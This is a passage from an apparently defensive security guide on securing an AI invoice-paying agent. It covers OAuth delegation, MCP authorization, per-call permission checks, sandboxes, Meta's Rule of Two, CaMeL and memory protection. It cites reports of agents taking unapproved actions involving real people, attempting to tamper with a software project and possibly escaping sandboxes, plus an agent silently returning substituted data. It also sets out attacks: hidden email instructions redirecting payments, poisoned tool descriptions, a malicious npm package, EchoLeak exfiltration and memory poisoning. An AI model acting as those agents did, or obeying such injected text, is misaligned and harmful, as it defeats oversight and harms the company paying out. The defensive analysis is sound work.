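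Aegis Labs (2026) argued for a new scheme in its response to the NCCoE. It considers agents a third class of actor, distinct from people and service accounts, and says existing systems do not fit them well. Aegis Labs has an interest in this conclusion because its response promotes its own specifications, but the argument has some force. Companies usually give identical copies of a program the same workload identity because the copies behave alike. Two copies of the invoice agent may behave differently if one has read a malicious email, and the company may want to stop only that one.

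This difference doesn't require a new scheme, because a SPIFFE identity can include a name for each copy. There is a stronger case for something new to handle permission. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the web's new identity layer for agents will show who is making a request but not whether to allow it. The payment tool may be able to confirm that the invoice agent is calling but not that the payment is legitimate. A better identity scheme would not solve this, because legitimacy depends on the contract, the bank account and the authority behind the request.

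Reusing existing standards is also more practical, because a credential is useful only if the other side accepts it. The company's email provider already accepts OAuth, but a new scheme would need support from the provider, the bank and every supplier. The company should therefore use existing standards for its own agent and add the agent's version and responsible manager to its records.

Connections between organisations are harder, because each must decide whose certificates to trust. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa says that even the US government has no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities across its agencies. Until its suppliers agree on such a system, the invoice company can treat a message from a supplier's agent like an email from a stranger, and check any new bank details with a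 person it already knows at the supplier.

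## Passing a person's authority to an agent

The invoice agent's certificate proves which program is making a request, but not whose authority the program is using. Suppose a clerk who may approve payments of up to €1,000 asks the agent, which may pay up to €5,000, to settle a bill for €3,000. A payment tool that checks only the agent's limit will pay the bill. The tool can refuse only if it can tell that the request came from the clerk.

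A delegation chain is the sequence of grants that passes a person's authority to an agent, and then to any other agent it calls. Companies mostly build these chains with OAuth, which the invoice agent uses to read email.

### From consent to expiry

To connect the agent to a clerk's mailbox, the agent's software sends the clerk's browser to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens for the mailbox. The clerk logs in there, so the agent never handles the password. A consent screen names the agent and lists the permissions (called scopes in OAuth) it is requesting, such as reading or sending mail. If the clerk agrees, the authorization server returns a one-time code through the browser, and the software exchanges the code for an access token.

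The token usually identifies the clerk and the service that should accept it (its audience), and lists the scopes and an expiry time. The mail service checks all of these on every request, along with the signature of the server that issued the token. The model takes no part in these checks, so hidden text in an email can't change their result.

An access token may last only an hour, but the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the software uses to get new access tokens without asking the clerk again. The agent then keeps its access until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it. A clerk who clicked "allow" in January may have forgotten by June that the agent can still read the mailbox.

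### Impersonation and delegation

The IETF's 2020 standard for passing authority between programs, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the agent gets a token that names only the clerk, so the payment tool can't tell the agent from the clerk. In delegation, the token names both the clerk, whose authority is being used, and the agent using it.

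To request delegation, the agent's software sends the authorization server a token for each party and gets a new one back. The table shows how this could work for the invoice agent.

| Stage | Field | Content | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | `subject_token` | A token that identifies the clerk | Clerk |
| Request | `actor_token` | A token that identifies the agent | Agent |
| Request | `audience` | The payment tool | |
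| Request | `scope` | Create a payment | |
| New token | `sub` (subject) | The clerk's identifier | Clerk |
| New token | `act` (actor) | The agent's identifier | Agent |
| New token | `aud` (audience) | The payment tool | |
| New token | `exp` (expiry) | 14:10 today | |

The clerk's token can also contain a `may_act` field naming the agent as a permitted representative, so that the authorization server can refuse any other program that tries to act for the clerk. The server should also check the identity of the program making the request. Jones and colleagues warn that without that check, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others.

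If the software sends only the clerk's token, the result can only be impersonation. Even if the software also sends its own token, the authorization server decides whether to name both parties in the new token. A company that buys a product with "OAuth token exchange" should therefore ask to see a decoded token and check that it has an `act` field.

### The clerk's limit and the agent's limit

Once the payment tool knows both parties, it can apply both limits. The next table adds a manager who may approve up to €20,000.

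| Request | Tool checks the agent only | Tool checks the person only | Tool checks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk asks for €900 | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Clerk asks for €3,000 | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Manager asks for €12,000 | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

If a system checks only the agent's limit, the clerk can use the agent to exceed their own limit by €4,000, which makes the agent a confused deputy. If the system checks only the person's limit, as happens with impersonation, the agent's own limit no longer applies when a senior manager uses it. The safe limit is the lower of the person's and the agent's, which is €1,000 for the clerk and €5,000 for the manager.

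OAuth doesn't calculate this limit. A scope such as "create a payment" doesn't include an amount, so a developer has to program the payment tool to look up the clerk's limit in the finance system and compare it with the agent's. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls it a common mistake to rely on a token's scopes without this kind of check.

The clerk could still get around the rule by asking for three payments of €1,000. The tool should therefore add up all payments for the same invoice before applying the limit.

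The agent also starts work by itself when an invoice arrives by email. It then uses its own authority, and the token names no clerk. A clerk who can't approve the €3,000 bill could forward it to the agent's inbox and let the agent pay it under its €5,000 limit. This workaround is harder to prevent, but the company can do so by requiring every payment without a named requester to match a purchase order approved by someone with enough authority for the amount.

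### Reducing authority at each step

An agent that gives part of its work to another agent should pass on only the authority that part needs. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to limit permissions to the exact resources, operations and times a task requires, and to revoke any extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends. They also want organisations to prohibit agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". The agencies probably mean that every delegation needs approval, an end time and a record, although the literal wording would permit an unapproved delegation that had a timer and a record.

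The invoice company could follow this advice by keeping a register of grants. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay invoice 4471, the agent asks a second agent to check the contract, and the second agent needs a clause translated.

| Grant | From | To | Permission | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clerk | Invoice agent | Read the supplier's contract; pay invoice 4471, up to €1,000 | 14:30 |
| B, under A | Invoice agent | Contract agent | Read the supplier's contract | 14:15 |
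| C, under B | Contract agent | Translation agent | Read clause 7 | 14:05 |

Before issuing a token for a new grant, the authorization server looks up the grant above it. The server refuses if the new grant includes any permission the one above lacks, or if it expires later. The translation agent then can't make a payment, even if clause 7 contains hidden instructions to make one. The server, not the agents, should write to the register, because an agent that has been tricked could record a grant the clerk never made.

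Token exchange supports only part of this. A token can list earlier agents by nesting one `act` field inside another, but Jones and colleagues treat those names as information only. The service that receives the token must base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current agent. Because that service won't reduce permissions based on the earlier agents, the authorization server has to do so when it issues each token.

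A token request that covers several services can also grant more access than anyone intended. If the request lists two scopes and two services, the token carries both scopes at both services. For example, an agent that needs to read contracts and write emails might request "read" and "write" for the contract database and the mailbox. The resulting token would also let it rewrite contracts. Using a separate token for each service avoids this.

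None of these checks happen if an agent gives its own token to a sub-agent. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may create sub-agents and long delegation chains that operators can't always see. The scaffolding should therefore keep an agent's token from its sub-agents and make each sub-agent request its own.

### The current MCP rules

The latest version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (28 July 2026) makes authorization optional, so a tool that supports MCP doesn't necessarily check anyone's permission. It describes how authorization should work for MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, when agents reach them over the web. Programs on the same machine should take their credentials from their local environment instead.

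When the agent calls a protected server without a token, the server rejects the call and returns the location of its authorization information, usually with the required scopes. The agent's software must then name that server in its token request, and the server must reject any token that was not issued for it. If the agent later attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server should reply with the missing scopes, and the software can ask the user to approve them.

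Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also prohibits a server from passing the token it received to another service. Suppose the contract database's MCP server stores its files with a cloud provider. To fetch a contract, the server must get a separate token from the provider's authorization server instead of forwarding the agent's token.

The ban exists because each service uses tokens to identify its callers. If the provider accepted a forwarded token, its logs could show the agent as the caller when the request came from the MCP server. The agent could also use the token directly with the provider, bypassing the MCP server's rate limits and checks. An attacker who broke into either service could use tokens stolen there to access the other. A provider that checks a token's audience would reject a forwarded one anyway, so the ban matters most where a provider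 doesn't make that check.

MCP is less clear about how the server should get its second token on the clerk's behalf. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, May 2026), a developer's article, notes that the specification leaves this to whoever builds the server. It also points to an open request for MCP to support token exchange. A developer in a hurry may give the server one powerful account at the provider. That obeys the ban, but the provider can no longer tell which clerk a request is for.

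One of the rules on scopes tends to increase an agent's authority. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the agent's software should ask for every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol explains that general-purpose software can't judge individual scopes, so the user and the authorization server should decide. Asking for every listed scope is safe only if the list is short, and the same document describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

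MCP also recommends that the software combine old and new scopes when it requests more access, so that earlier tasks keep working. As a result, an agent that needed permission to issue one refund may keep it long afterwards, although the Five Eyes agencies advise revoking such rights immediately. Because MCP doesn't require combining scopes, the invoice company could instead use a separate token for each payment and discard it afterwards.

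MCP's guidance also describes how an attacker can reuse someone's consent. Some MCP servers connect many agents to an outside service under a single OAuth identity. When a clerk approves access, the outside service may store a cookie in the clerk's browser to avoid asking again. An attacker can then register a program with the MCP server and send the clerk a link that requests access for it. If the clerk clicks the link, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives a code they can exchange for a token. MCP requires these servers to get the clerk's consent for each program before contacting the outside service.

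### Salesloft Drift and Vercel

Two large breaches have already spread through OAuth grants to AI tools. Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, had access to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. Salesloft, which owns Drift, traced the breach to attackers who entered its GitHub account between March and June 2025. According to the company's statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attackers then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

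Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

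One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), which learned on 23 August that an outsider had reached its customer support records. Customers sometimes paste credentials into support messages, and Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data. The company replaced them all and found no suspicious use. Drift's permission to read support records had also exposed keys to other systems, which nobody had meant to give it.

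The thief also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues state that only accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift were at risk, and that the thief could not have reached other accounts at the same company. The damage to Workspace was small because each mailbox required a separate grant.

In the other case, one employee's grant was enough to put an employer at risk. In June 2025, Context.ai launched a workspace in which AI agents could act in users' other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes a March 2026 intrusion into the company's cloud systems, during which the attacker probably also took users' OAuth tokens. Vercel, a web hosting company, was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

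Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, moved from there to the employee's Vercel account, and entered an internal environment. The attacker then decrypted settings that customers had not marked as sensitive, which could include API keys and database passwords. Vercel told the affected customers to replace these keys and passwords, and closed the incident on 16 October.

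Both companies trace the breach to Context.ai but emphasise different causes. Context.ai points to the employee's broad "Allow All" grant and to Vercel's settings, which appear to have allowed it. Vercel's bulletin doesn't mention "Allow All" and describes the attacker as highly sophisticated. Neither company explains how a stolen token led to control of the whole account, so it is unclear whether a narrower grant would have stopped the attacker.

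In both breaches, the thieves took tokens from the vendors' systems and used them directly, so filters for malicious prompts would not have helped. The companies do not describe anyone tricking a model in either case. Short-lived access tokens would have helped only a little if the vendor stored refresh tokens beside them. The invoice company can reduce this risk by blocking employees from connecting unapproved applications to their work accounts and cancelling unused grants. After its breach, Salesloft shortened sessions on its internal systems and limited privileges to the minimum each function needs.

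### Permissions that express a purpose

The clerk wants the agent to pay invoice 4471 if the goods have arrived and the price matches the contract, but the scope "create a payment" allows any payment. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension from 2023, lets a token specify details such as the amount and the recipient's account, which would prevent the agent from sending the money to a criminal's account. The payment tool and the authorization server must both support the extension, and a token still can't be used to check whether the goods have arrived.

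*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South, Marro and colleagues, proposes letting people describe permissions in ordinary language, which software translates into access rules that a person can inspect. It also extends OAuth and OpenID Connect with one credential for the agent and another that records what the user delegated. The translation would make precise permissions easier to write, but it can be wrong. For example, software might turn "pay our usual suppliers" into a list of everyone the company has ever paid, including someone who defrauded it last month. The person giving the instruction should therefore approve the resulting list as well as the wording.

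Consent also covers actions the person can't foresee. The invoice agent makes 12,000 calls a month, so one click in January could authorise 144,000 calls by the end of the year, some through tools the agent didn't have when the person clicked. Asking about each call would be useless, since nobody would read the requests. A reasonable compromise is to ask again when the agent gets a new kind of permission, and to let every grant expire after a few months.

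A company can also take the decision away from individual employees. rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026) describes an MCP extension, released in June, that lets a company's login system grant access to every approved server when an employee logs in. This makes it easier to keep out tools like the one the Vercel employee connected. But employees may give an agent access without noticing, so the list of approved servers needs careful review.

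### Chains between organisations

Inside one company, a single authorization server can issue every token and keep the register of grants. That stops working when the invoice agent sends a request to a supplier's agent, because the supplier has its own server and no access to the register. The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 white paper similarly concludes that existing OAuth methods suit agents within one organisation but fall short when agents work across several or delegate to one another. It favours tokens that name both the user and the agent over letting the agent impersonate the user.

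The July version of MCP fixes a smaller problem that arises when agent software uses several authorization servers. The list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026) says that the software must store its credentials separately for each server and never use one server's credentials with another. This makes it harder for a malicious server to collect credentials meant for a legitimate one. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that a typical deployment can involve many relationships between agent software and authorization servers, because users, agent software and servers may belong to different organisations.

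Two Internet-Drafts address how tokens record the chain of delegation. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to name the acting agent in several types of token, so that a supplier's system could recognise that a clerk's request came through an agent. That version expired on 1 November. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines rules for preserving and checking the whole chain as one token replaces another. This draft, which expires on 17 December, has six variants. A chain can be declared or cryptographically verified, and it can disclose all the parties, some of them or only the current one.

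Disclosing the full chain would show the supplier which clerk and which internal agents handled an invoice. Hiding them protects the company's privacy but leaves the supplier less to check. Even a complete, verified chain proves only who passed authority to whom. If the clerk had no right to approve €3,000, the payment is illegitimate even if the five signatures after the clerk's are valid.

### Revoking authority during a task

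Suppose that at 14:00 the clerk asks the agent to pay an invoice, and at 14:02 a manager discovers that the clerk is working with a criminal and revokes the clerk's access. The agent has already exchanged the clerk's token for one that the payment tool will accept until 14:10. Under the token exchange standard, cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel the new one, so the payment can still go through at 14:05. The gap between revoking the clerk's access and stopping the agents grows if another agent further along the chain holds a token that lasts longer.

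ASD's ACSC recommends having a central service decide at runtime whether to allow each request. If the payment tool checked with this service at 14:05, the check would show that the clerk no longer had access. However, the agent stops whenever the service fails, and another organisation's tools may not be able to use the service. The invoice company could make the live check only for payments and changes to supplier records. For reading contracts, it could accept a delay of a few minutes before a loss of access takes effect.

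Stopping the agent halfway can cause errors. If the manager revokes access after the agent pays the invoice but before it records the payment, the invoice still appears unpaid, and the next clerk may pay it again. The payment tool should therefore record each payment itself and use the invoice number to refuse duplicates.

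## Limiting the tools and actions an agent can use

A valid token lets the invoice agent reach the payment tool, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a credential does not establish which actions its holder may take. The company has to decide which actions the agent may take with each tool and enforce those limits in software that the model cannot change.

### Writing a permission table

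The company starts by listing every function the agent can call. The list is often longer than people expect because a single MCP server can offer many tools. An email server might let an agent read the inbox, delete messages and set up forwarding rules. The invoice agent doesn't need the last two, so the company should remove them instead of telling the model not to use them.

The next step is to separate reading from writing. If the contract database has a tool that runs any database command, the company should replace it with one that can only search. CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) recommends giving each tool a single purpose, for example by having it run a prepared statement, which is a database command that a developer writes in advance. The model fills in only the search term. CoSAI cites a demonstration involving the database company Supabase, in which text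 in a support ticket could make an AI coding tool expose private tables. The coding tool had direct access to the database and more permissions than it needed.

The company then restricts the parameters, the values the model supplies in a call. The NSA (2026) guidance on MCP, released on 20 May, recommends checking every call for missing fields, excessive sizes and values outside the expected range. Removing a parameter is safer still. If the payment tool takes an invoice number and looks up the bank account in the supplier file, the model never supplies an account number. The hidden text in the €4,800 email then can't redirect the payment, as long as only a person can change the supplier file.

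The table shows what these steps could produce for the agent's eight tools.

| Tool | Access | Values the model supplies | Check at every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Read | Message number | The message is in the invoice mailbox |
| Search contracts | Read | Search term | The contract belongs to the supplier on the current invoice |
| Look up purchase order | Read | Order number | The order belongs to the same supplier |
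| Read memory | Read | None | The notes concern the same supplier |
| Store a note | Write | Invoice number and outcome | The note contains no bank details |
| Release payment | Write | Invoice number and amount, up to €5,000 | A person has verified the supplier's account, the order covers the amount, and the agent has made fewer than ten payments in the past hour |
| Send email | Write | Text of the reply | The reply goes to the address in the supplier file |
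| Message a supplier's agent | Write | Invoice number and status | The receiving agent belongs to the same supplier |

These checks tie each task to one supplier, so the agent can no longer read one supplier's contract and email the prices to a competitor. A criminal who poses as a supplier learns little unless they have also broken into that supplier's mailbox, because replies go to the real supplier's address.

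### Checking permission at every call

The policy engine, the central service that checks a person's authority at runtime, can also apply the table. When the model requests a payment, the scaffolding sends the request to the policy engine, which looks up the current supplier record, the order and the number of recent payments. The tool pays only if the engine approves the request. If the engine doesn't respond, the tool should refuse the payment.

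The customer support agent in the Five Eyes guidance, which relies on permissions from start-up, has no such check. A start-up check happens before the agent has received any support tickets, so it can establish whether the agent may ever change customer accounts, but not whether it should change a particular account in response to a particular request. The system can decide that only when the agent requests the change.

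Frequent checks don't help if the policy is too broad. In the scenario, the organisation gave the scheduling component wide access without a thorough review, and an attacker later compromised the component. A policy that let the component use every account function would also have allowed the attacker's calls.

Checking each of the invoice agent's 12,000 calls would add only four minutes of waiting a month, at 20 milliseconds per check. ASD's ACSC also recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, which the policy engine could do by refusing all further payments.

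### Sandboxes and network limits

The policy engine checks only the calls that reach it, so it would miss code that runs without calling a tool. A spreadsheet attached to an invoice could run such code by exploiting a bug in the program that opens it. A sandbox limits the damage because the operating system, or a layer beneath it, controls which files and connections the code can use. The company could open each attachment in a new sandbox with no credentials or network connection, pass the extracted text to the agent, and then delete the sandbox.

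Many companies run MCP servers in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. CoSAI warns against treating a container as a strong security boundary. Containers on one machine normally share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can let code escape its container. CoSAI suggests adding stronger isolation, such as Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine.

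For higher-risk agents, the NCSC recommends blocking network connections by default and allowing only those the task requires, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The invoice agent needs to reach its model provider, the email provider and a few internal systems. A list of approved addresses alone would still let it do anything at the email provider that its credentials permit. The NCSC therefore suggests adding service-aware proxies, which inspect each request and could let the agent read a message but not create a forwarding rule.

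EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work email and files, involved a weak limit on outgoing data. The security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025 that an outsider's email could make Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Copilot had a filter for malicious prompts and a list of approved web addresses, but it lacked a check on the data sent through those addresses, and a Microsoft service on the list could pass data on to an outside address. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

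The NCSC advises organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, the ready-made software that many developers use to build agents. A model's safeguards include its training to refuse harmful requests, and a framework may ask the user to confirm each tool call, though CoSAI notes that users can often switch this confirmation off. CoSAI also warns that some developers build overly powerful tools because they trust the model to use them safely, even though a weaker model may later replace it. The payment limit should therefore be in the payment tool or the policy engine, where it still applies if the company changes its model or framework.

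The NCSC also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape their sandboxes. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, this advice followed a government-backed assessment in July 2026 that found 19 cases, across 10 test runs, in which agents took autonomous actions involving real people or organisations. The most serious was a failed attempt to tamper with an open-source software project. To limit what an escaped agent can reach, the NCSC recommends separating the system that runs the agent from its supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model.

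### Meta's Rule of Two

A company can also choose an agent's permissions on the assumption that some prompt injections will succeed. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in the table within one session. The invoice agent has all three properties.

| Property | In the invoice agent | A way to remove it |
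|---|---|---|
| A. It can process untrustworthy input | It reads email from outsiders | Accept invoices only from trusted senders |
| B. It can access sensitive systems or private data | It searches contracts and uses the payment tool | Read email in a session without those tools |
| C. It can change state or communicate externally | It pays and emails suppliers | Prepare payments for a clerk to release |

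Meta says that an agent that needs all three properties in one session should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta does not define "reliable", so the invoice company would have to judge whether its payment tool's checks were good enough.

Trusting known senders is a weak solution for invoices, because criminals break into suppliers' mailboxes. Having a clerk release every payment is safer but takes about 33 hours a month. Splitting the work into two sessions saves most of this time. In the first session, the model has no tools. It reads the email and outputs a supplier number, an invoice number, an order number and an amount. Ordinary software rejects any field that contains anything except digits. The second session starts with an empty context, receives the four numbers, and can search contracts and make payments.

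A hidden instruction can't fit into four short numbers, so it doesn't reach the session that pays. A complaint about damaged goods won't fit either, and a clerk would have to handle it. The attacker can still choose the numbers, including the amount, so the payment tool must check them. ASD's ACSC recommends a similar separation of duties, with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". Separating the sessions also makes David C's rule on reducing privileges practical, because the session that reads a stranger's email has no access to the payment tool.

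Simon Willison, whose earlier work partly inspired the rule, objected in November 2025 that combining properties A and C can be harmful even without B. Property B covers sensitive systems, which would include a payment tool, and this partly addresses his objection. But a company might not classify its public website as sensitive, and a malicious email could still make an agent deface it.

Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, calls the rule a good starting point but "not enough". It advises companies to map how data and actions move between all their agents, tools and data sources. Such a map would show, for example, whether text from the first session could reach the second through the agent's memory.

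The rule also treats each property as either present or absent, so an agent that can read one contract counts the same as one that can read every file in the company. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or a user who approves a warning without reading it. Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and reports no tests of it, so the support for it comes from reasoning about how attacks work.

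### Harm from permitted calls

An agent can cause harm even if every call is within its permissions. The NSA describes an MCP server for GitHub, where developers store code in public and private repositories. Users let the server's tools read and write to all their repositories, so a compromised tool could read private content and publish it in a public repository.

The invoice agent's permission table has a similar gap. Suppose a dishonest supplier with a verified account asks how much remains on purchase order 2231. The agent looks up the order and replies that the balance is €4,700. The supplier then invoices that amount for goods it never delivers. The invoice matches the order, so the agent pays. Every call passes the table's checks, and the supplier never needs to hide an instruction.

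The company could prevent this fraud by requiring a delivery record before payment. It could also let the agent send only standard replies, so that it can't disclose how much money remains on an order. But these fixes prevent only sequences of actions that someone has anticipated.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, restricts sequences of tool calls more generally. One model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions but no untrusted text, and it writes a short program that specifies the tool calls. A second model reads emails and documents but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and can block a call that breaks a rule about how data may be used. For example, it could stop the agent from emailing information from a purchase order to a supplier.

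Under CaMeL, an email can affect the values in the program and which of the planned steps run, but it can't add a new tool call. If the program pays when an email confirms delivery, a false confirmation leads to a payment, so the company would still need to check its own delivery records.

### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's restrictions make an agent less capable. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it on AgentDojo, a common test of agent security. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which one agent delegates work to four others. Applying CaMeL to each agent reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

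The two results come from different tasks, so the larger loss doesn't mean CaMeL has become worse. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without any rules about data, so their figures reflect only the loss from fixing the plan in advance. Rules that block some data transfers could reduce task success further.

Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. A CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its program, so it can't add one when a search returns something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can. Invoices are more predictable than maintenance problems, so the loss may be smaller for the invoice agent. If it failed on an extra 13.4% of invoices, a clerk would have 134 more to handle each month, which would take about four and a half hours at two minutes each.

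This estimate assumes that the agent reports its failures. In several of the maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The program sometimes didn't detect the substitution and continued. An invoice agent that made this mistake could compare a bill with last year's contract and pay the wrong price without a clerk seeing it.

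*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to the agent, and found that most either reduced task success considerably or were insecure. Some defences that restrict an agent's actions did protect it. Attacks worked best when the user let the content the agent read determine the action, as in "do whatever this email asks". An instruction such as "check this invoice against the contract and pay it if they match" is safer because the user specifies the action, and only details such as the amount come from the invoice.

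### Tool descriptions and look-alike servers

A permission table is useful only if each tool does what the company believes it does. Companies often install MCP servers written by strangers, but according to TechInformed, MCP's specification acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its own principles on consent and tool safety. The specification leaves enforcement to the developers of the agent software and servers.

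When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends the name and description of each tool, and the scaffolding normally puts them in the prompt. A malicious description can therefore work as a prompt injection, an attack CoSAI calls tool poisoning.

The NSA describes a demonstration in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description when the user installed it, then switched to a harmful one after its second use. The harmful description caused the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. A company can store a hash of each approved description to detect changes, and block any tool whose description has changed. This won't detect a server that changes its behaviour but keeps its description.

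An attacker can also publish a tool whose name resembles that of a legitimate one, and a developer or a model may choose it by mistake. The NSA reports that agent software often has no way to specify a unique identifier for a tool. If an approved server and a malicious one both offer "send_email", the malicious version may run. The invoice company's list of approved tools should therefore identify the publisher and server as well as the tool.

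### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, a malicious package called postmark-mcp affected users who wanted to send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Someone had copied a genuine MCP server from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. Postmark says it had no connection with the package. The first 15 versions were harmless, but version 1.0.16 secretly copied every email to an outsider. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the package had about 1,500 downloads a week and credits the security company Koi Security with the discovery.

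The main missing control was a review of updates. A company that accepted new versions automatically would have installed the harmful one. CoSAI recommends pinning, which means specifying one exact version and checking its hash before installation. Pinning would have protected existing users who stayed on an earlier version, but not someone who first installed the package at version 1.0.16. Checking the publisher would have protected both groups, because Postmark had not published its MCP server on npm.

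A network allow list might not have stopped the theft, because the extra copies could leave through the same email service as the genuine messages. A separate program that checked each email's recipients after the package had prepared it could have blocked the extra copies. The invoice company should therefore not rely on a third-party email tool to enforce the rule about who may receive messages.

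The Stack reports that removing the package from npm did not end the problem. Anyone who had installed it still had to realize they had it, delete their copy, and replace any credentials that might have leaked.

### Approved lists and software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components and versions inside a piece of software, helps a company find such a package. If every agent has an up-to-date SBOM, the company can search them all for "postmark-mcp 1.0.16" in minutes. An SBOM would not have shown that the version was malicious before Koi Security discovered it. It also doesn't show what a remote server is running, unless the server's operator provides an SBOM and keeps it accurate.

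CoSAI recommends combining SBOMs with a list of approved MCP servers, a documented security review of each, and regular scans for unapproved servers. In its paper, CoSAI sorts 34 threats into 12 categories and classifies seven of the threats as specific to MCP, eight as known problems that take a different form in MCP, and 19 as conventional. Security teams can therefore do much of the work with methods they already use.

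NSA is more critical of the protocol itself and says MCP's adoption has outpaced its security model. It warns that a server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without the user's approval. It also says many popular MCP servers are no longer actively maintained. NSA recommends choosing maintained projects, applying the strictest available code review and running servers locally where possible. Its guidance predates MCP's July 2026 version, which still makes authorization optional.

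Pinning can delay security fixes. The NSA describes a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, that let attackers run code on the user's machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed it, so a company that had pinned an earlier version and forgot to update it would have remained vulnerable. The invoice company should name someone to watch for security notices, test each update outside the live system and approve it. If a fix is urgent, the company could disable the affected tool and have clerks do its work until the review is complete.

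## Protecting what an agent remembers

A company can pin the version of every tool but not the agent's memory, because the agent adds a note after each invoice. These notes, about 1,000 a month, can influence later payments, and much of their content comes from strangers' emails.

### Session context, persistent memory and document stores

The session context is everything in the prompt for the current task, and the scaffolding discards it when the task ends. Persistent memory carries information from one session to later ones. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which the agent saves each request together with its output. When a new request arrives, the software finds the most similar past records and adds them to the prompt as examples. A document store, such as the contract database, is a collection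 of files that the agent searches but normally can't change.

| Store | How long it lasts | Who writes to it directly | Who can influence what it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session context | One invoice | The company and its scaffolding | Anyone who emails an invoice, and anyone who runs a connected tool |
| Persistent memory | Until someone deletes it | The agent and administrators | Anyone whose text the agent reads before it stores a note |
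| Contract database | Until staff replace the contract | Purchasing staff | Suppliers, who draft some of the contracts |

An email that leads the model to store a false note has the same effect as giving the sender write access to the agent's memory. A company that checks only database permissions will miss this risk.

Coding agents often keep their memory in an ordinary text file. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) discusses a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggested installing missing software packages, which was normal, helpful behaviour but gave malicious content a way in. OWASP argues that memory files and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) are part of an agent's trusted operating environment. Development teams should therefore review changes to memory files as carefully as changes to code.

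### Why poisoned memory is worse than a single injection

An ordinary prompt injection stops working when the session ends, but a false note in an agent's memory can redirect a payment weeks later. The incoming email is genuine by then, so a filter has nothing malicious to detect. Free text in memory can also carry an attack from the session that reads email into the one that makes payments.

Poisoned memory can also reach people who never saw the malicious text. If all the clerks share one memory, a false note from one clerk's session can affect everyone's work.

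The note also looks like the agent's own knowledge. Microsoft (2026) explains that an AI assistant treats a planted entry as a legitimate user preference. If a clerk asked the invoice agent why it had used a particular account, it might give the reassuring answer that this was the supplier's account on record.

### How often memory attacks succeed

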